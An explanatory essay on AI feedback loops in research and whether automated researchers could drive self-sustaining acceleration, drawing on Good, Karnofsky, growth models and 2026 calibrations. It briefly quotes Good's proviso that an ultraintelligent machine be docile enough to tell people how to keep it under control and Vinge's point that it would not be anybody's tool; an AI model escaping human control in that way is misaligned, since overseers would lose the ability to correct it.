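# AI feedback loops in science and technology, and whether simulated human researchers could drive them

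## What the feedback loop is and where the idea comes from

The AI feedback loop is a cycle in which artificial intelligence helps with research and the research produces better or cheaper AI. AI systems do some of the research, such as writing code or running experiments. That work yields better methods and machines, such as a way to train a model with less computing or a faster chip. Developers use these to build more capable AI systems or to run many more copies of existing ones. These systems then do more research than the earlier ones could, and the cycle repeats.

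AI companies already run a partial version of this loop. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a British government introduction from November 2026, describes AI agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments for the companies that build them. In some projects the agents also propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

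Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several forms that the better methods and machines can take. An AI could make the next model cheaper to train, adjust its own weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned), rewrite its harness (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions), or design better chips and better processes for making them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops that run at very different speeds. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only has to wait for a new model to train. The chip production loop has the longest because somebody has to build the factories, and the chip technology loop falls in between. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop belongs to a whole research arrangement made up of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers. None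 of these loops requires a program that rewrites its own code.

### Why human minds set the pace

Computers have helped with research for decades, including research that led to better computers, without causing runaway progress. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, explained that this was because computers could not do everything needed to come up with new ideas and make more computers. People had to do the rest, and the number of people grows slowly.

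The work AI can't do limits how much it can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes ten months of human work and AI does nine months' worth instantly. The project now takes one month. Making the AI a thousand times better at its share would not shorten the project further, but an AI that could also do the remaining work would.

Software that could do all of it would lift the limit, because software is easy to copy. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, but after a single training run, a model's owner can run as many copies as the available computers can support, at different speeds, and delete the spare ones. The supply of researchers would then depend on chips and electricity. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, forecast in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the effective workforce of each leading AI company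 would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software.

The human share of the work has shrunk a good deal since Karnofsky wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. Anthropic expected its staff to stop writing code and only review it, so that the speed of human review would limit the pace of the work. Human thinking still limits progress, but the limit has moved from doing the work to choosing and checking it.

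### From Good's machine to PASTA

The idea is about as old as the programmable computer. In a 1951 book review, quoted on Stafforini's page *recursive self-improvement*, the British statistician Irving John Good guessed that machines would go from being our inferiors to our superiors at about the point where a machine could do its own programming. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces a similar idea to Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would not take long to surpass human powers.

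A decade later, Good (1962) worked out the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science", meaning progress far faster than any before, in which human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. An editor's note at the end raised a doubt that is still relevant: some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very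 long time to make progress on them.

The version usually quoted came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway but passed over its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not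 be anybody's tool.

The weakest point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". A better designer finds better designs, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, and his premises don't settle which effect is larger. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit. His "proportionality thesis" is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes his wording among its dated quotations from sixty years of this literature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", made a starker claim in a 2008 post of that title. He argued that a process good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either stall or "FOOM" (improve explosively), with only a tiny chance of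 anything like human-scale progress in between. AI has now helped to build AI for several years, and progress has been somewhere in between. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that people have been inside that loop all along, so nobody has yet turned the process wholly on itself.

In 2021, Karnofsky shifted the focus from intelligence in general to research. He used the term PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", to mean AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology, whether as a single system or a collection of systems.

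He introduced the term partly to avoid the argument over artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less whatever a human mind can. PASTA could be narrower, since it need not be able to comfort a patient or make people laugh. How much narrower is less clear, because research requires many ordinary human skills (learning a new field, dividing up work, noticing a colleague's mistake) and the definition includes *all* the activities that matter. The more useful difference is that PASTA is defined by its effect on the pace of science rather than by how closely it resembles a mind. The definition doesn't mention cost, which matters because artificial researchers that cost more than human ones would add few researchers.

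Karnofsky's argument also requires less capable machines than Good's, which has to be cleverer than any human being before the feedback loop starts. PASTA systems only have to be as good as people at research, including research into making more PASTA systems, because the growth comes from the number of systems. Karnofsky left open whether they would also edit their own minds and set off an intelligence explosion, and thought science could advance explosively even if they did not. He made the same case for copies of human beings, using the Duplicator, a thought experiment about a machine that duplicates people, and the idea of digital people, computer simulations of human beings that think and act as those people would.

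### How machine learning might produce it

Karnofsky's sketch of how to build PASTA starts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network began in a random state. After each game, training strengthened or weakened connections in the network so that it came to associate certain positions with winning. After a huge number of games, AlphaZero played extremely well.

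Karnofsky imagined doing the same with a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". The moves would include downloading papers, taking notes, and designing experiments or manufacturing processes, and a panel of human judges would rate how much the play was advancing science. He called this wildly impractical and offered it only as an illustration. The trouble is that a panel of scientists might need years to judge the play, whereas a chess game has a winner within minutes.

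In his more realistic picture, developers train different AIs for different roles, such as writing papers, designing blueprints and criticising them. People who already do these jobs supply much of the training data. Other AIs learn to be judges. One assesses whether a paper is original and another whether it contains errors, and developers use their judgements to train a third AI to write papers that are both original and correct. One judge can also help train another. An AI that sees how often later authors cited a paper can supply the right answers for one that sees only the paper and the literature before it. Once AIs cover enough roles, "manager" AIs learn to assign and oversee the work.

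AIs might also pick up general human abilities, such as learning from a textbook or brainstorming. This would take huge amounts of trial and error, but an AI could then learn a science from few examples, much as a student does. Karnofsky expected this to come from many systems, each with its own revenue, rather than from a single project. They would take over more and more tasks until some set of them could do everything in science and technology that used to need a person.

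Parts of this existed by 2026. At Anthropic, agents delegate hours of work to other agents, and an automated reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. The roles are closer to Karnofsky's sketch than the training is. He imagined a separate AI for each role, whereas Anthropic uses versions of one general model, Claude, for all of them. The judges seem to be the weak point in his plan. An AI trained to judge originality from citation counts learns what gets cited instead, and it is much easier to establish that a program has a bug than to establish what an idea is worth.

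### Speeding up, sustaining itself, running away

People who discuss the loop often conflate three claims. The mildest is that AI speeds up research, including AI research. A stronger one is that the speed-up sustains itself, so progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds people, money or chips. The strongest is that there is runaway growth in AI capabilities.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has three meanings, which makes it easy to slide from one to another. According to a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some people use it for any feedback from AI into better AI, some for feedback strong enough to give faster-than-exponential growth, and some only for improvement that needs no human at all. Ord's use is very broad and includes cases where humans do nearly everything or the gains soon fade. In that broad sense, recursive self-improvement is not new.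 John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthropic uses the phrase only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, so the company could write in June 2026 that AI was speeding up its work but that recursive self-improvement had not arrived.

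Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dropped the phrase and defined the two stronger claims exactly. *Self-sustaining acceleration* occurs when AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. An *intelligence explosion* occurs when capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Most people use the term more loosely, for any very rapid runaway rise.

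The mild claim can be true while the others are false. Suppose a laboratory adopts AI and its pace of progress rises by 40 per cent. The better AI it then builds adds a further 20 per cent, the next generation 10, and each later gain is half the one before. AI speeds up AI research in every round, yet the pace levels off at about twice its starting level. This happens in any loop where the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them. From a rough calibration with 2026 data, Cunningham and colleagues think the real loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they also find that it is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will become self-sustaining soon.

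Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's argument that even if machines took over all AI research, progress might not sustain itself, because ideas could keep getting harder to find or computing for experiments could run short. Faster progress over time is not good evidence of a self-sustaining process either, since companies may simply be adding computing and staff. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion that considers the work required as well as the time. Each system must help build a successor that is better at building the next one, either by needing less work for a similar advance or by making a larger advance with the same resources, and these gains must continue across a series of systems.

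A second distinction is between acceleration that sustains itself and acceleration that reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord illustrates it with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed doubles every two years, and at some point AI takes over the labour behind the doublings. The next doubling still takes two years, but it makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the one after it takes a year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, because making chips or training a model takes some minimum time, the intervals shrink to three months and stay there. Computing then gets sixteen times faster every year, but its speed is finite at every date. Ord proves more generally that if the time for one trip round the loop cannot fall below some fixed length, no gain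 per trip, however large, produces an infinity.

Toby Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects progress to become literally infinite, since the equations would stop fitting reality before then. The practical worry is the long period of steep growth before that point. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he considers an intelligence explosion from recursive self-improvement unlikely but credible. A self-sustaining acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback to change over time, so progress might speed up for a while and then slow as data, chips or human judgement run short.

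### Four kinds of artificial researcher

An artificial researcher is any software that does the work of a human researcher. The arguments so far hardly depend on the kind of software. Good, however, thought in 1965 that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and that man would probably build it "in his own image". In his lizard-to-Newton plan of 1962, the machine would learn as a baby does, from demonstration, reward and punishment, and later from conversation.

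The companies now closest to automating research mostly build AI that is not modelled on people. Their systems learn from a great deal of human writing, but developers want working code and correct results, whether or not the system reaches them as a person would. The remaining kinds all copy something from human beings. A brain emulation copies one particular brain, using measurements of it to build a model that works the same way. In principle, it could succeed without anyone understanding how thought arises from the brain's parts. A system that learns as people do copies the process by which a child or a student becomes competent, so its makers would need a good theory of learning but no brain scan. An imitation copies what people produce. Developers would train it on researchers' papers, code, notes and messages until it does what those researchers would have done.

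These categories overlap. Karnofsky's sketch of PASTA draws on two of the human-based kinds, the data from people already doing the jobs and the AI that studies textbooks like a student. He also noted a difference that could affect speed. Digital copies of particular people might stay attached to their identities and personalities, while a PASTA system might quickly make any edit to its own mind that improved its research.

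## How more researchers turn into faster progress

Whatever kind of artificial researcher comes first, its effect on progress depends on what happens when the number of researchers rises. Economists have studied this question for human researchers for decades, and their answer starts from the fact that an idea isn't used up when someone uses it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a treatment for diarrhoea made by mixing a few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar with water. Diarrhoea used to kill millions of children in developing countries, partly because parents withheld fluids. Once somebody had found the right proportions for the mixture, any number of parents could use them.

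Economists call ideas non-rival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains Paul Romer's Nobel-winning work on this with the example of a car company that builds an exact copy of a factory making 100 cars a day. The company has to hire a second set of workers and buy a second set of machines, but it already has the design of the car and the idea of an assembly line. Doubling the workers and machines doubles the number of cars. If the design also improves, the number more than doubles, so output per worker rises. Finding the better design costs the same whether one factory or a thousand will use it. Since everyone can use each new idea, ten times as many researchers can give everyone up to ten times as many new ideas.

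This ties growth to the number of researchers but leaves open how strongly. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviewed models of this kind and found that a larger population generally raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. If it raises the growth rate, extra researchers speed up progress permanently. If it raises only the level, they speed up progress for a while, and then growth returns to its old pace.

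### The research equation

Several growth models of the early 1990s made the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that this does not fit the industrialised economies, which greatly expanded their research without growing any faster. His alternative comes down to one line (leaving out a constant that depends on the units):

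yearly gain in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, meaning how much people can produce from given labour and machines, and L is the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles yearly progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies progress by only about 1.4, perhaps because rival teams make the same discoveries. The exponent could be above 1 if researchers in a larger community specialise more and learn more from each other.

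The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, a given team raises technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is an ever smaller percentage. If β were negative, each idea would make the next so much easier to find that the percentage would rise every year. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, rejected a negative β because it implies that growth rises by larger and larger steps. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year over the nineteenth century, but it did not rise by more than another 1.5 points in the twentieth.

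For any β above 0, the growth rate of technology falls toward zero if L stays constant, because A keeps rising and L^λ does not. If β = 2 and a constant research workforce initially raises technology by 2 per cent a year, growth slows to 1 per cent a year after 25 years and 0.4 per cent after a century. By then technology has slightly more than doubled, whereas steady growth of 2 per cent would have raised it about sevenfold.

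If L instead grows at a steady rate n, growth in technology settles at λn/β. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the research workforce has to grow by 4 per cent a year to keep technology growing at 2 per cent. Long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers is rising, so a single doubling of the workforce speeds up growth only temporarily. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort that goes into it.

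### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with progress in several industries. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. That pace held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers to sustain, so progress per researcher fell by about 7 per cent a year. Crop yields in the United States rose steadily by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort on them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

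These figures imply very different returns to research for chips and for the whole economy. Over the 43 years, chip density rose about three-million-fold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. That is a return of about 5, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in researchers went with roughly 5 per cent more transistors per chip. If productivity in the whole economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 80 years, as output per person did, it rose fivefold while research rose 20-fold. That is a return of about 0.5, and accounting for the slowdown would make it lower.

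The economist Teresa Fort and colleagues think that growth has become harder to find but ideas have not. They linked census records on American firms to patents, which measure ideas more directly than productivity does. Asterisk reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50 per cent after 1977. The figures vary too much to be sure of a rise, but they rule out the kind of fall that Bloom and colleagues describe. Breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones, tripled per dollar of research. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), the relationship between a firm's growth in patents and its labour productivity has also stayed fairly steady. Asterisk concludes that markets have got worse at rewarding good ideas, since more productive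 firms no longer take market share from less productive ones as readily as they did.

This objection is stronger for the whole economy than for chips. Transistor density measures the technology itself, and weak competition between firms doesn't obviously explain why each doubling needs more engineers. A steady number of patents per dollar also doesn't show that β is 0. If productivity depends on the percentage growth in a firm's patents, a constant number of patents per year still means slowing productivity growth. But the patent evidence makes the economy-wide return of 0.5 less reliable as a measure of research, because some of the missing growth may be due to discoveries not being put to good use.

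### A machine that copies people

The number of human researchers can grow only as fast as people raise and educate them. Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* describes a hypothetical machine, borrowed from the comic strip Calvin and Hobbes, that removes this limit by instantly copying adults with their skills and memories. Each copy costs something, but people can make any number of them, so more resources would be enough to produce more researchers, as with artificial ones. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could run the experiments she has no time for, and other copies of her could go into physics or computer science.

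Karnofsky illustrated the effect with a toy economy. In the first year, 100 people produce 1 unit each, and every 10 units allow them to make one copy of a person. They also have five new ideas, which raise output per person by 5 per cent. In the second year there are 110 people, each producing 1.05 units.

Going further requires a rule for how many ideas the copies have. The table assumes that the number of ideas rises in proportion to the number of people, so 110 people have 5.5 ideas, and that each idea always adds 1 per cent. These assumptions correspond to λ = 1 and β = 0 in the research equation. They are generous because they leave out any rise in the difficulty of finding ideas.

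| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Productivity growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 116 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 122 | 1.11 | 135 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 135 | 1.18 | 159 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 151 | 1.25 | 189 | 7.5% |
| 6 | 170 | 1.35 | 229 | 8.5% |
| 7 | 193 | 1.46 | 282 | 9.6% |
| 8 | 221 | 1.60 | 354 | 11.0% |
| 9 | 256 | 1.78 | 457 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 15.1% |
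| 11 | 363 | 2.31 | 839 | 18.1% |
| 12 | 447 | 2.73 | 1,221 | 22.3% |
| 13 | 569 | 3.34 | 1,902 | 28.4% |
| 14 | 759 | 4.30 | 3,260 | 38.0% |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.93 | 6,429 | 54.3% |
| 16 | 1,728 | 9.14 | 15,793 | 86.4% |
| 17 | 3,307 | 17.0 | 56,343 | 165% |
| 18 | 8,941 | 45.2 | 404,222 | 447% |

At first, output takes more than four years to double. From year 15 it more than doubles every year, and between years 17 and 18 it rises sevenfold. If the population had stayed at 100, with five ideas a year, output in year 18 would be only 229.

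Output takes off even without the generous assumption about ideas. Suppose productivity grows by 5 per cent a year however many people there are, so that thousands of copies raise it no faster than the original hundred did. The take-off then comes later, but from the forty-seventh year on output more than doubles annually, because each person produces a little more every year and so pays for new copies a little faster.

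Whether growth accelerates depends on what allows the number of researchers, L, to grow. Suppose L can rise only in proportion to A, as it would if a fixed stock of computers ran artificial researchers and A measured how efficiently they ran. Putting A in place of L turns the growth rate into A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies what the researchers achieve by 2^λ and the difficulty of their work by 2^β. Growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β, that is, if the return to research is above 1. If the two are equal, growth is steady, and if β is larger, growth fades. With the rough returns above, chip research would easily meet this condition, but the American economy as a whole would not. A version of the same condition applies to AI research.

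In Karnofsky's economy the copies also work, and their output buys further copies. Each person produces A units a year, enough for A/10 copies, so the population grows at a rate of A/10, which rises with any improvement in technology. Combined with the research equation, this means the growth rate of technology settles at λ/(1+β) times A/10. At any given level of technology, growth would be ten times slower with β = 9 than with β = 0. But the growth rate is still proportional to A, so it keeps rising, and in the equations A reaches infinity in a finite time. How quickly ideas get harder to find affects only the date. If technology reached a ceiling, the copies would then multiply at a constant rate.

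All this assumes that copies need nothing except what other copies produce. Kremer's model includes land, which is fixed. As more people share the same land, output per person falls until income is too low for the population to grow without another improvement. Growth then accelerates only if λ is greater than f × β, where f is the fixed input's share of output. This is the same test as for a fixed stock of computers if f is 1, and growth always accelerates if f is 0. Kremer thought a third was a generous figure for land in a farming economy and used a tenth in an example that included capital. With a return to research of 0.5, growth would accelerate as long as f was less than half.

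For artificial researchers, the fixed input is more likely to be energy or chips than land. Over a couple of years the supply of chips is nearly fixed, but over decades people can build more factories, so f should fall as the period gets longer. The formula also assumes that extra labour or machinery can always produce a bit more from the scarce input. If nothing can replace that input, output stops rising at the level its supply allows. Karnofsky accepts that atoms and energy set such a limit, but thinks the economy could be doubling every year or every month before reaching it.

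### Ten thousand years of growth

Karnofsky argues that this kind of feedback loop drove the world economy for most of history. Better technology meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas.

Kremer turned this into a model with two assumptions. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Technology also limits population, because people multiply until income per head falls back to its old level. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, so the population grows faster than exponentially. He tested the model against population estimates going back to one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by about 0.04 per cent a year from then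 until the year 1, by 0.07 per cent until 1600 and by about 2 per cent in the 1960s. Over the whole record, annual growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people.

Kremer's second test compares regions that rising seas separated around 10,000 BC, at the end of the ice age: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster. By 1500 the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia 0.03. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the odds at 1 in 24 that the four regions still inhabited would, by chance, rank in the same order by technology as by size. This is suggestive, but the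 sample is tiny, the regions also differed in climate, plants and animals, and the model predicts only about a sixth of the Americas' actual population density.

Then richer people began to have fewer children, a change called the demographic transition, and higher output made people richer instead of more numerous. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had extended the old trend and, apparently in jest, predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Karnofsky thinks economic growth has been fairly steady in recent times because higher output no longer leads to more people, and he expects that the Duplicator, or software that did the same job, would restore that link.

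Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), studied economic output instead of population. His series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 with world output of $73.6 trillion. He fitted a model in which growth can speed up as output rises, and random shocks such as plagues push growth up or down. When he ran it forward from 2019, world output in the model reached infinity around 2047, give or take 16 years.

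He thinks the acceleration follows from ordinary economics, though he doesn't expect infinite output. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each input goes from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. A generation later, output is 1,764. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, growth doesn't accelerate this way because technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

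In Roodman's model, there is an even chance that the world economy will be growing at least 30 per cent a year by 2043, while standard extrapolations give about 3 per cent or less. Davidson asked whether to believe such forecasts in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. That question led to Davidson's long report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Karnofsky relies on the report for the claim that growth models accelerate, under plausible assumptions, once output can produce more people.

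One reason for doubt is the quality of the old data. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures both Kremer and Roodman use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of ancient output are weaker still. As Hanson (2000) explains, the economic historian Brad De Long derived many of them from the population figures, using a relation between population growth and income that seems to hold for about 1850 to 1950. An output series made this way can't independently confirm the population series.

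Kremer responded to doubts about the population estimates. Random errors would hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low in one period makes growth to the next look too fast. He also found the same relationship in three other sets of estimates and in the data after 200 BC alone. A bias shared by all the historians is harder to rule out, though he pointed out that McEvedy and Jones pictured population rising in steps after great inventions and then levelling off, which differs from his theory. Early growth rates must also have been tiny, or there would have been far more people by the year 1. The claim that population growth sped up is therefore well supported, but exactly how it sped up remains uncertain.

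A few separate jumps in growth could produce much the same record as a continuous feedback loop. When Roodman fitted his model only to the years up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also far above what earlier history suggested, and output since 1990 was low by the same standard. He takes this as strong evidence that the nineteenth century broke with the past. If new institutions or scientific methods caused the break, adding people might not produce another one. Kremer accepts that social changes may have made each person more inventive around 1800, but argues that the link between population and growth shows up in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before industry affected either.

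The research equation also explains why growth didn't accelerate in the twentieth century, even though the research workforce kept growing long after the demographic transition. The workforce grew 20-fold over 80 years, or a little under 4 per cent a year, and a workforce that grows at a steady rate gives steady progress. Progress keeps accelerating only if the workforce grows at an ever faster rate, which people have never achieved by training a larger share of a slowly growing population.

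## When AI research speeds itself up

The research equation takes the number of researchers as given. That is reasonable for crops or medicines, since a better strain of wheat does not directly increase the number of plant breeders. AI is unusual because it can do part of the work that improves it. Progress in AI can therefore supply some of the research effort that would otherwise have to come from a growing population. Cunningham and colleagues add this feedback to the research equation.

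In their model, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation developers need to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computation, A doubles. Between 2019 and 2026, the computation needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold.

Higher efficiency makes AI more capable because developers can train a stronger model on the same chips. More capable AI adds to research effort, a single quantity that combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computers that run experiments. More research effort brings further gains in efficiency, and the cycle repeats. Cunningham and colleagues hold the stock of chips fixed, so any acceleration must come from the loop.

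The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2 per cent, and that each 1 per cent gain in capabilities raises research effort by 0.4 per cent. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then raises research effort by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. The elasticities multiply because the output of one link is the input of the next, so one weak link can hold back the whole loop. If more capable models added nothing to research effort, the product would be zero however fast the algorithms improved.

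Whether the loop sustains itself also depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. With research effort R in place of the number of researchers, the equation is

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

Let s be the product of the two links, so that R rises in proportion to A^s. The growth rate then becomes A^(λs−β), which rises with A only if λs is greater than β. Dividing by β and writing out s gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

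return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

With the invented figures above and a return to research of 1, the product is 0.8. AI speeds up the research, but each improvement raises the difficulty by more than the extra effort can offset. A return of 1.25 would bring the product to exactly 1 and produce steady exponential growth, and a higher return would make growth accelerate.

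### Putting in the numbers

The return to research depends on how fast efficiency has grown relative to research effort. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that efficiency roughly triples every year. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also triples, which makes the return 1.

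They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one score. They assume that doubling an algorithm's efficiency is worth as much as doubling the computation, so they use the slope of the index against the natural logarithm of training computation, about 6.5, for both. Each doubling of computation or efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

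Nobody has measured the remaining number, which is how much research effort rises with each point on the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, 1 × 6.5 × this number must exceed 1, so the number must exceed about 0.15, or roughly 15 per cent more research effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would have reached a self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

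A rough estimate of the actual response is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped programmers. In a survey Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, its engineers estimated their gain from AI at about fourfold. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 (1.39) by 16 points gives 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point. The product of all three factors is 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining loop needs.

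A larger uplift would not necessarily change the result, because the number of points matters just as much. A twelvefold uplift gives 0.155 per point over 16 points, which just reaches the threshold, but only 0.10 over 24 points, which falls short.

The result is also sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency growth that include 2.5-fold for the initial training of large models and tenfold for all the software behind a model, including later stages of training. The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The table shows what happens to the threshold if research effort still grows threefold a year.

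| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Response needed per point | Product, with a fourfold uplift over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.07 | 1.18 |

In the last row, the loop is already self-sustaining. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of its assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten, so the data do not exclude any of these rows. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

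The fourfold figure is a weak point too. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the engineers overestimated their gain. Even an accurate figure would measure only how much faster people do their own tasks, and human labour is only part of research. By one estimate they cite, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has the same weight in research, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point. The product then falls to 0.19 with a return of 1, and to 0.39 even with the tenfold rate of progress.

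Averaging over 16 points has the opposite drawback, since it hides any recent strengthening. Suppose the first doubling of productivity took twelve points and the second took only the last four. The average would still be 0.087, but the latest response would be 0.17, above the threshold. There are signs of such a trend. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

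Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate how strongly research effort responds to capabilities without asking engineers. If AI companies spend their money where it does most good, this response equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one. From older data, they estimate that one point on the index is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies. At 30 per cent, running AI researchers would have to take up just over half of all research spending to reach the threshold of 0.15. At 15 per cent, even spending the whole research budget on them would fall very slightly short. No company publishes this share, though it would be better evidence about the loop than a survey of engineers.

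### Once AI does all the research

This calibration describes laboratories where people still do much of the work. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers the later stage when AI can do every task involved in improving AI software. In the simplest version, better software only lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the two links multiply to 1 and the return to research has to exceed 1, as in the earlier case of a fixed stock of computers.

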